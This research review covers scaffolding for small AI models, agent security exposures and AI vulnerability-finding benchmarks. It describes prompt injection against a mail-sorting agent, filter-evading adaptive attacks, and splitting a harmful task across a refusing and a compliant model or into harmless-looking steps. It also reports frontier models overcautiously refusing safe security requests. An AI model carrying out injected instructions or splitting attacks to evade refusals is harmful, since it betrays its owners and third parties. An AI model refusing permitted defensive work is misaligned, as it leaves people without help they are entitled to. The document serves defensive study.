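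Retries only work where the attacker can start again from the same state. Someone with a copied password file can keep guessing indefinitely, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues measured single-attempt success separately for targets that limit retries. Longer attempts stopped helping after 40 rounds, and retraining the model used 7.1 hours of the eight-hour budget. Most of the gain from that budget is therefore available only against targets that can be reset or copied.

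### Scaffolds that models write themselves

Writing a good scaffold by hand takes time and knowledge of the task. Several 2026 studies have a model write it instead, and in some of them a cheaper model outperforms a larger one.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. In the study, Flash wrote code to check whether a move is legal, played games with it, and revised it whenever the game reported an error, which took about 14.5 revisions on average. During play, when the code rejects a move as illegal, Flash proposes another. Over 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. On 16 one-player games, it earned an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

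The researchers showed that a cheaper model with a rule checker can beat Pro, a larger model that played without one. Both models are hosted, so the result does not come from a model that people can download. They had also removed the lists of legal moves that some games normally show, which made a checker more valuable.

Flash also wrote programs that played the one-player games without a model. These programs averaged 0.870, slightly above GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting (0.844), and cost almost nothing to run. A model may therefore be needed only once, to write the program.

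A stronger model can also write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a cheap hosted model, on tests of working out what other people believe. The scaffolds raised its score by 0.275 on average. The best one raised it from 0.489 to 0.912, above an unscaffolded Gemini 3.5 Flash on several tasks. The expertise came from the stronger model, which worked out the method once for the cheap model to apply.

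Extra attempts can't explain every such gain. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), code learned from earlier failures handled routine parts of web research and browsing. The method cut model calls by 76% to 92% and still had the highest average success rate in five of six settings. The smallest model tested gained the most.

Scaffolds that a model revises over many rounds have done less well in equal-budget comparisons. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using three hosted models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method got five attempts or rounds per task. A single attempt with the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. When the model made five separate attempts and picked the one it thought best, the success rate was 72.3%. With the revised scaffold, it was 67.4%.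 GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

When every method could use the tasks' own tests, retries scored 82.0%, while the revised scaffold scored 69.7% on a single attempt and 79.0% when any success in five attempts counted. GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest of the three models, gained almost nothing from the revised scaffold (56.9% to 57.4%) but rose to 74.1% with retries.

Long games were the exception. Revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and by 11% on another set. Like the games in *AutoHarness*, these give much more detailed feedback during play than a single pass or fail at the end of a task, so the model can identify which part of its scaffold is wrong.

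*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from automatic revision into fitting to the test tasks, extra computation, and a remainder that might carry over to new tasks. In many settings, fitting and extra computation account for a large share of the gains. Testing on new tasks reveals only the fitting, so a scaffold may still do better on them because it uses more computation.

### Do weaker models gain more?

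Usually they do. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested models on reasoning over long texts, first directly and then in several scaffolds:

| Model | Direct answer | Best scaffold | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% | 8 |

With its best scaffold, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen came close to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in some scaffolds, but not to GPT-5.6 Sol's direct score. Choosing each model's best scaffold after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates all four gains, and a model that starts at 0% can't score any lower.

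The same pattern appears on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that OpenHands, one of the elaborate scaffolds it tested, beat a minimal scaffold by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results in which the spread between scaffolds shrinks from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code comes within a point of the best.

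Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three other open-source scaffolds at four model sizes. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best of the others scored 0.271. The gap was similarly wide with a different 2-billion-parameter model, at 0.779 against 0.239. With 4 billion parameters the scores were 0.876 and 0.801, and with 35 billion they were 0.941 and 0.896. These last two differences are too small to establish with 18 tasks.

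The gap at 2 billion parameters arose largely because agents in the other scaffolds stopped early. They had time for dozens more attempts, but the study didn't test what those would have achieved. The gain is also fragile. When Wang and Huang reran nine of the tasks, a later release of their own scaffold scored 0.788 with the small model, down from 0.914 for the release in the main comparison.

A model can also be too weak to benefit, as E2B was with the Explorer. *Beyond the Model* found signs of such a threshold too. For some models the gain didn't fall steadily as ability rose, perhaps because the weakest couldn't use a complex scaffold reliably.

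The kind of mistakes a model makes may predict its gain from a scaffold better than its overall strength does. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) tested scaffolds that revised themselves for bug-fixing in eight programming languages. The revised scaffolds mostly corrected careless errors in execution and did little for a model that misunderstood the bug. Gains on Python were about zero for all three models, which already made few careless errors there. GPT-5-mini, a cheap hosted model, gained little in any language because its remaining failures were in finding the faulty code and working out a fix.

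There is also direct evidence that stronger models do not always gain less from scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that they would gain less, then tested three scaffolds on five hosted models with general research questions. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model instead gained the most from a structured scaffold. The benefit depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. All five models were strong, so the results are weak evidence about small ones, but they mean that gains need not disappear as models improve.

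### The correlation in an eleven-model test

*The Agent Is Not the Scanner*, by the practitioner shad0wmazt3r, provides what looks like the clearest evidence for the rule. It tested 11 models on identifying the flaws in 20 code snippets, with and without written guidance on what to look for. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms. Models that scored below 0.60 without the guidance gained 0.066 on average, and those at 0.75 or above lost 0.038. The correlation between a model's baseline and its gain was −0.81.

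Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the gain is the score with guidance minus the baseline. Luck that raises the baseline therefore lowers the gain by the same amount. Suppose two models would both average 0.60 and the guidance does nothing. If one happens to score 0.55 at baseline and the other 0.65, and both then score 0.60 with the guidance, the model that looked weaker appears to gain 0.05 and the one that looked stronger appears to lose 0.05.

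The size of this effect depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose that the guidance helps every model equally and that both sets of scores are equally noisy. If a share s of the variance in baseline scores is noise, the expected correlation between baseline and gain is:

r = −√(s ÷ 2)

Setting s to one fifth gives −0.32. If the baseline differences were only noise, the result would be −0.71. Baselines in this test ran from about 0.48 to 0.84, too wide a range to be mostly noise. The artefact therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the −0.81 correlation. With only 11 data points, chance could also have changed the correlation substantially.

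The 11 points are not independent either, because they come from six models, two of them run at several reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 nano gained 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 at three of its settings and lost 0.06 at the fourth, a medium setting, which looks more like noise than an effect of ability. Since shad0wmazt3r ran each baseline three times, a better analysis could rank the models by one run and calculate the gains from the other two, so that luck in the ranking would not affect the gains.

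### When a scaffold makes things worse

Scaffolds can cause large losses on particular tasks. In *LongHarness Bench*, one scaffold cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to 10% on finding an unusual memo and from 44% to 0% on finding a pair of equivalent programs. Another raised accuracy on the memo task from 44% to 100% but lowered it on a constraint-solving task from 58% to 42%. An average over tasks would hide most of these changes.

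One reason the gain disappears is that a scaffold can replace a method that already works. *AI4AI at Test-Time* warns that builders have to apply scaffolding selectively to stronger models to avoid breaking correct behaviour. General instructions seem especially likely to cause this problem. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an ablation in which long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while a revised system prompt by itself lowered the score by 2.3.

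The gain can also disappear when the scaffold includes tools the task doesn't need. When shad0wmazt3r added security tools to the written guidance, the average F1 fell to 0.61, below the 0.66 the models scored with no help. The snippets couldn't be run, so the tools had nothing to act on, and their descriptions only took up context and made the models more likely to call them. Each model was run only once. The same practitioner found the tools essential on live puzzles.

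A large gain from scaffolding is most plausible when a small model can already do the individual steps but quits early, breaks rules or loses track, and something outside the model can detect these failures. Scaffolding adds little when the model doesn't understand the problem or already works carefully. Plain retries can achieve much of the same improvement on security puzzles, so an estimate of what a small model can do should start from its success over many attempts, if the target allows repeated attempts.

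## Which combinations of capabilities create a security exposure?

An attacker can build an agent to break into other people's systems, and the danger depends on the parts the attacker can put together. An attacker can also take over someone else's agent through the text it reads, in which case the danger depends on what the owner has connected it to.

### The parts of an attacking agent

| Part | Who or what supplies it | What its absence prevents |
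| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The model, or the operator in its place | Adapting when a target differs from what the attacker expected |
| Code execution | The scaffold | Acting without a person to type in the commands |
| Network reach | The operator, who decides where the agent runs and what it can connect to | Touching any machine except its own |
| Credentials | The operator, or the agent if it finds some on the way | Entering as a legitimate user, so the agent needs an exploit |
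| Memory across steps | The scaffold | Using an address or password many steps after finding it |
| Willingness to comply | The model, and the provider's filters if there is a provider | Getting help with steps that are openly harmful |
| Running without a provider | The operator, with downloaded weights and a machine that can hold them | Working where no company can monitor requests or cut off access |

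The model itself supplies only planning and compliance with harmful requests. The scaffold experiments showed that small models plan poorly, so a small open-weight model mostly offers an attacker compliance and independence from a provider, on cheap hardware.

Each capability adds little danger without the others. For example, a better model makes little difference if the agent has no network connection, or if it has one but the model still can't decide what to do with it. The same upgrade can therefore be harmless in one system and complete a dangerous combination in another.

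A model's lack of something the attack needs also stops the attack only if the attacker can't get it elsewhere. A skilled person can do the planning, and an attacker can buy stolen passwords. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) counts speed and scaffolding as sources of added capability even when attacker and defender have identical model weights.

Code execution may be the capability that helps beginners most. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes capture-the-flag exercises that were hard for people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve them in under an hour with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself. The models also improved over that period, so the agent loop doesn't explain all of the improvement. Claude Code also normally uses large hosted models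 rather than small ones.

### When one part is almost enough

Some attacks seem to need only one of these parts. A stolen administrator password can let someone into a network without an exploit or AI. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions the agent is authorised to take.

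A working exploit is another example. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, built a benchmark from 430 known flaws and gave models three separate jobs for each: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit. Three security experts rated how much work would remain for an attacker who already had the proof of concept:

- **Level 1:** it shows that the flaw is reachable, for instance by crashing the program.
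- **Level 2:** it gives the attacker some control, but too little to achieve anything yet.
- **Level 3:** it gives a strong, reusable capability that still needs further engineering.
- **Level 4:** it achieves the unauthorised result, or would after a trivial change such as a different file name.

To test the scale, the researchers gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. On the 27 level-4 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26, up from 15 without the proof of concept, and MiMo V2.6 Pro also succeeded on 26, up from 21. On the 24 level-3 tasks, DeepSeek rose from 14 to 17 and MiMo from 11 to 18. Neither model produced a working exploit on any of the nine level-1 tasks that the researchers added for this experiment.

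A level-4 proof of concept is thus nearly a complete weapon, and a chatbot with no tools could supply one as text. The danger still depends on combining it with a willing attacker's access to a vulnerable machine, but the attacker may already have everything except the text. A safety assessment that looks only for complete attacking agents would miss this case.

### Who refuses, and who succeeds

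Saebo and colleagues ran seven closed and three open-weight models on all 1,290 jobs. Each agent could run code and had a budget of five million tokens per job. When asked for a proof of concept or an exploit, it also received a description of the flaw, so those results don't measure the ability to find flaws. The researchers counted explanations and proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

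Five of the closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4% of the risky jobs that the researchers could check automatically. Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones (93.0% versus 75.8%).

The open-weight models hardly ever refused. GLM 5.3 refused no jobs, DeepSeek five and MiMo ten. They completed 59% to 64% of the 162 risky jobs that had an automatic check, and 62% to 68% of the safe ones. Much of their lead over the closed models comes from accepting more jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of safe requests, but it succeeded on 78.1% of those it accepted.

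These results are about open weights and don't show what a small model can do, because the researchers grouped models by access rather than by size. They also ran all three open-weight models through a hosting service, so none of the ten is evidence of what a model can do on a workstation.

Nearly all refusals came from the provider rather than the model. Of 5,614 refusals by the closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's content filter or from a switch to a fallback model. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from the hosting company's filter, which would not be there if someone ran MiMo on their own machine. In 12 jobs that ended in a refusal, the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files.

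Each model did each job only once, and automatic checks cover only the jobs where a check was feasible, so a gap of a few points means little. Pairs of experts also disagreed about 18% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky, and a filter can hardly do better than the people who define those categories.

Overcautious filters also hinder defenders. Saebo and colleagues say that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, hosted frontier agents refused some of the company's defensive work, and the company switched to running open-weight models itself.

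### Splitting a harmful task

An attacker can combine two models to complete a harmful task that neither would complete alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them. Many harmful tasks contain a hard part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the hard part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one. The attacker doesn't have to bypass the capable model's safeguards, because that model never receives a harmful request.

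The goal in the main test was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The test used 300 pairs, each made up of a programming exercise and a flaw. A Claude 3 model wrote sound code for the exercise, and an open-weight model then added the flaw.

| Open-weight model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
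| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself because it refused. The gains depended on the other model's code. Splitting the task didn't explain them, since Mistral 7B did worse when it carried out both steps itself than when it wrote the flawed program in one go.

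The Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gained little, while the similarly sized Mistral 7B beat every other model in the table, so parameter count was a poor guide to which weak model was useful. Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to grow as both models in the pair improve, which seems likely. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 graded the programs and Claude 3 Opus had helped write the exercises.

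The researchers also had the weak model split up the task. It wrote harmless tasks related to the real one, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The smallest models may not be able to do this, since the 2-billion-parameter model in the Mingbird tests divided up even a simple job badly.

An attacker can also split a task into several requests to a single model. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested ten models from mid-2025 on eight attacks that a low-skilled opportunist might try, each divided into harmless-looking steps. The models rarely refused a step, even though they recognised the safety concern when the researchers asked about it separately. A provider that judges each request on its own has little reason to block any of them.

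Most of the models wrote functionally complete code. The most usable code came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, so the strongest results again came from hosted models rather than small downloadable ones.

The study also measured human uplift directly. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second, task-by-task analysis estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it, but the interval (46% to 72%) includes 50%, which would mean no effect. The uplift is probably real, but eight tasks are too few to say how large it is.

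Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best performers. Part of that may be the same statistical artefact as in shad0wmazt3r's eleven-model test.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that small models on people's own computers, especially groups of them working together, are as good as frontier models and will pass from person to person without guardrails. The point about guardrails is hard to dispute, but the claim about ability goes further than the measurements support. A small model in a well-fitted scaffold has matched a frontier model on narrow jobs such as budget approval, but on long texts a small model remained well behind even with the best scaffold.

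### Turning an honest agent against its owner

An agent can do harm even when its operator isn't malicious and its model refuses harmful requests. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to violate its safety policies. They note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

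Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an outsider can write.
- It has some way to send data out.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says the problem arises because instructions share one context and the model can't reliably rank them by where they came from.

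Filters that look for malicious instructions reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep rewording the message. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who let attackers adapt to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although researchers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority.

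When someone finds a vulnerability that leaks data from a commercial product, the vendor usually closes the route the data took. People who connect a downloaded model to tools they choose themselves have no vendor to do this for them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule and broadens the last one. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

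### A mail-sorting agent

Suppose a small firm runs an 8-billion-parameter model on an office computer to sort its mail. The agent reads new messages, looks up earlier correspondence, moves messages into folders and sends routine replies. Because the model is local, no AI company sees the mail. But the agent still meets all three of Willison's conditions, including the ability to send data out, which it has through the mail program. An outsider could send a message instructing the agent to gather private messages and mail them to the outsider. The agent would read those instructions while sorting, and the model might follow them.

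The firm can remove any one of the conditions, at a price:

- **Untrusted content.** The agent handles only mail from known contacts. A stranger's instructions never reach the model, but new customers' enquiries don't either, and an attacker who has taken over a contact's account still gets through.
- **Private data.** The agent sees only the message in front of it and has no access to older mail. There is then little to steal, but replies lose the benefit of earlier correspondence. A hijacked agent could still send abusive mail in the firm's name.
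- **The way out.** The agent suggests folders and writes drafts, and a person moves and sends the messages. A hijacked agent can still write a misleading draft, and the firm saves less labour.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 by giving ChatGPT an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outbound network requests.

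Ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook because they can seem safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images stored on an outside server, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry data to whoever ran that server.

Human approval also protects less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the prompts they had to approve. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic checker would have stopped 89%. Anthropic was promoting the checker, and people may be more careful on their own machines than in a paid test. Still, a person who approves routine requests all day is a poor final safeguard. Anthropic also commissioned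 tests in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its hosted models with the checker on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and the tests didn't cover small models in other scaffolds.

Willison later updated his post to object to one pairing that Meta's rule allows. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage even without access to private data, as the abusive replies show. An agent that could adjust a pump would be a more serious case. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving software only the privileges it needs.

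### Security rules that a small model writes for itself

Some defences let an agent keep all three properties but use ordinary code to block harmful actions. The code needs rules for which actions the current task permits, and in several leading designs the agent's own model writes them. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can be trusted to write these rules. They ran four such defences on 15 open-weight models that are all small by total parameters, 13 with 1.7 to 12 billion and two with 32 and 35 billion.

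The test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The last row shows CapLite, the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
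| Progent | A list of permitted actions | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of inputs | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program for the whole task | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules then check | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

With Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes the rules for what is allowed, so a mistake can let an attack through. Progent's rules were both too loose and too strict. They let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, but also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that the agents tried to make under attack. Even without an attack, agents using Progent completed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 59.4% with no defence.

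With CaMeL, a mistake usually means that the user's task fails. The model writes a program, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from, and enforces rules that CaMeL's developers wrote. Few attacks succeeded, but small models often couldn't write a program that ran. Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce one in 68% of its attempts.

Using a larger small model doesn't solve this. Across the 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between capability and how often the rules failed. Without a defence, attacks succeeded more often on larger models in the same family. Of 929 attacks, 63 succeeded on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 278 on the 32-billion-parameter one. The smallest models may be safer here partly because they are bad at carrying out anyone's instructions, including the attacker's. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which completed more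 tasks than Qwen3.5-4B even though fewer attacks succeeded on it (114 compared with 191).

CapLite lets the model propose actions but leaves every decision about what is permitted to fixed code:

1. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists every action that will change something. Nothing later can add to this list.
2. The model looks up information with read-only tools.
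3. Code extracts possible values for any missing details, and the model picks among them.
4. Before each change, code checks that every recipient, amount, object or destination exactly matches something in the user's request. If one doesn't, CapLite asks the user.

A planted instruction can still mislead the model, but it can't add a payment or redirect one to an account that the user didn't name. This argument from the design is stronger evidence than the zero in the table, since the 12 defences in the Nasr and Carlini study also had good results at first. Tests on eight of the models support the argument. When the researchers removed the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, and when they let the model add actions after reading outside text, 53 did.

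CapLite makes agents less useful. With it, they completed 28.1% of tasks when nobody was attacking, less than half the rate without a defence. In 43% of the failures, the model's plan left out a change that the task required. An agent with a fixed plan also can't repeat an action for each item it finds or choose between actions based on what it reads. Requests for confirmation caused only about a tenth of the failures, and the experiment counted each request as a failure because nobody was there to answer.

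The guarantee also has gaps, because an outsider can still influence dates, the text of a message and the agent's final answer. CapLite doesn't stop an attacker from getting a particular sentence into that answer, so Xu and colleagues excluded from the attack count the 20 cases per model in which this was the attacker's only goal. All the results come from one benchmark.

CapLite suits a request such as "pay this amount to this account", which specifies everything that matters. It would work poorly for the mail sorter, which would have to ask before moving each message because a standing instruction to file whatever arrives doesn't identify any particular one.

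## Can small models find and exploit software flaws?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large hosted model, and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including old ones in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, two free operating systems. Within days, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis.

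The two sides were partly talking about different stages of the work:

- choosing which code to examine
- detecting a flaw in that code
- rejecting false alarms
- building an exploit
- patching the flaw

Small models can detect simple flaws when someone has already picked out the code for them to check. They also raise many false alarms, and there is little evidence that they can turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit.

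### Detecting a flaw in one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, without the rest of its file. He included what the function was for and which value came from the network, and asked for an assessment of the function's security. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

The flaw is a buffer overflow, in which the function copies data from a network message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data fits. All eight models found it, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B are known to be small by total parameters.

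The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to spot. Finding it requires noticing a missing check and then working out how arithmetic on very large numbers can make an apparently impossible condition true. Fort's prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how the numbers wrap around. Even so, none of the three small models reconstructed the whole flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b did, and it is open-weight and cheap but not small. Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

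Fort calls this pattern a jagged frontier, meaning that a model can do well on one security task and fail at a similar one. His third test was a short Java program that looks open to a classic database attack but discards the user's input before it reaches the database. gpt-oss-20b correctly classified the program as safe, while gpt-oss-120b and most of the large hosted models classified it as vulnerable. Some of the jaggedness may be luck, since many models got only one try, and Qwen3 32B was right about the Java program in three of four runs.

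### Recognising a fix

After Fort published his results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the original and corrected versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

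| Model | Total parameters | False alarms on the corrected FreeBSD code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 1 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 1 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 3 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | 2 of 3 | D |
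| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | not tested | C+ |

This makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, so no one could tell from their verdicts whether this function was safe. Their explanations of the original flaw were still largely correct, which would help a person who already suspected the function. The most common argument for a flaw in the corrected code was that a length could be negative, which is impossible for the type of number FreeBSD uses there.

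### How false alarms swamp real findings

Serious flaws are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can bury them. If a share b of files contains a flaw, the model detects a share d of those, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of the clean files, then:

share of findings that are real = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Suppose 35 of them contain a serious flaw and the model finds all 35.

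| False alarms per clean file | False alarms in total | Share of findings that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 23,310 | 0.15% |
| 5% | 1,748 | 2% |
| 1% | 350 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 50% |

The first row uses the rate from Fort's test of corrected code. That is too pessimistic for a whole kernel, because most files look nothing like a function that recently had a buffer overflow. But at 5%, someone who spends 15 minutes on each finding needs about 11 working weeks to check the list, and spends 98% of that time on code with nothing wrong with it.

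A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and 20% of the real flaws, the 5% row falls to 28 real flaws and about 87 false alarms, so almost a quarter of the remaining findings are real.

Running the program is a better check. Mythos checks suspected flaws by running the software with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal uses of memory. Carlini and colleagues encountered no false positives when they used this method on FFmpeg. It only works for flaws that cause such memory errors, and the model must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

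According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed. The 1,900 may not be typical, since Anthropic's policy was to send the most severe findings for review first. Still, 90.8% is far higher than the rate for a list in which 2% of the flaws are real.

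### Searching a whole codebase

Fort's critics objected that he had done the hard part himself by isolating the right function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this with five models, none of them small, and made eight attempts with each. When the models were given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw and simply asked to find the vulnerability, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding, in two of its eight attempts. On the OpenBSD file, the models did so in one of 40 attempts. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells a code scanner.

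When given only the FreeBSD function, all three hosted models recognised the nature of the flaw in every attempt, but none gave the complete explanation that Semgrep required for full marks. Narrowing the search from a file to a function evidently made a large difference. Examining a single function is also much easier than starting with an entire operating system.

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered with nano-analyzer, a scanner that goes through every file instead of choosing where to look:

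1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it.
2. A second call looks for flaws, with worked examples of common types.
3. Further calls review each finding over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

The scanner never runs the code it examines. When given the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, it found the flaw in two of three runs with gpt-oss-20b and in one of three with Qwen3-32B. On the corrected file, gpt-oss-20b did not falsely report the flaw in any of three runs. The same model had been wrong every time when it judged the corrected function in a single call, so this is direct evidence that the scaffold helps. But the test counted only alarms about this flaw, and a model can raise false alarms about other parts of the file. Fort also built the scanner after the flaw was public and tuned its prompts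 for memory errors of this kind.

He then ran it over the whole FreeBSD kernel with gpt-5.4-nano, a cheap hosted model. Ten hours of scanning produced hundreds of findings. With help from coding assistants, he reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and some were real flaws that had not been fixed. One was a memory error that had apparently been there for about 26 years, though FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled how serious it was. All the experiments cost under $100 in total.

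The kernel scan shows that a cheap model can find new flaws without anyone pointing it at the right function. It is weaker evidence about small models that people can download, because OpenAI has not released the weights of gpt-5.4-nano or published its size. When Fort gave open models the one file containing the 26-year-old error, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three runs and Qwen3-32B in two of three. However, the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort's benchmark for the scanner left out the harder OpenBSD flaw.

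In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such tools, ran the scanner with small open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings. One was a real defect, but not the flaw the test was meant to find. gpt-oss-20b produced 21 findings and also missed that flaw. At Gemma's rate, scanning the whole kernel would produce about 21,000 findings. That estimate is probably too high, because these files handle network messages and look more suspicious than most, but it shows that false alarms are a real problem.

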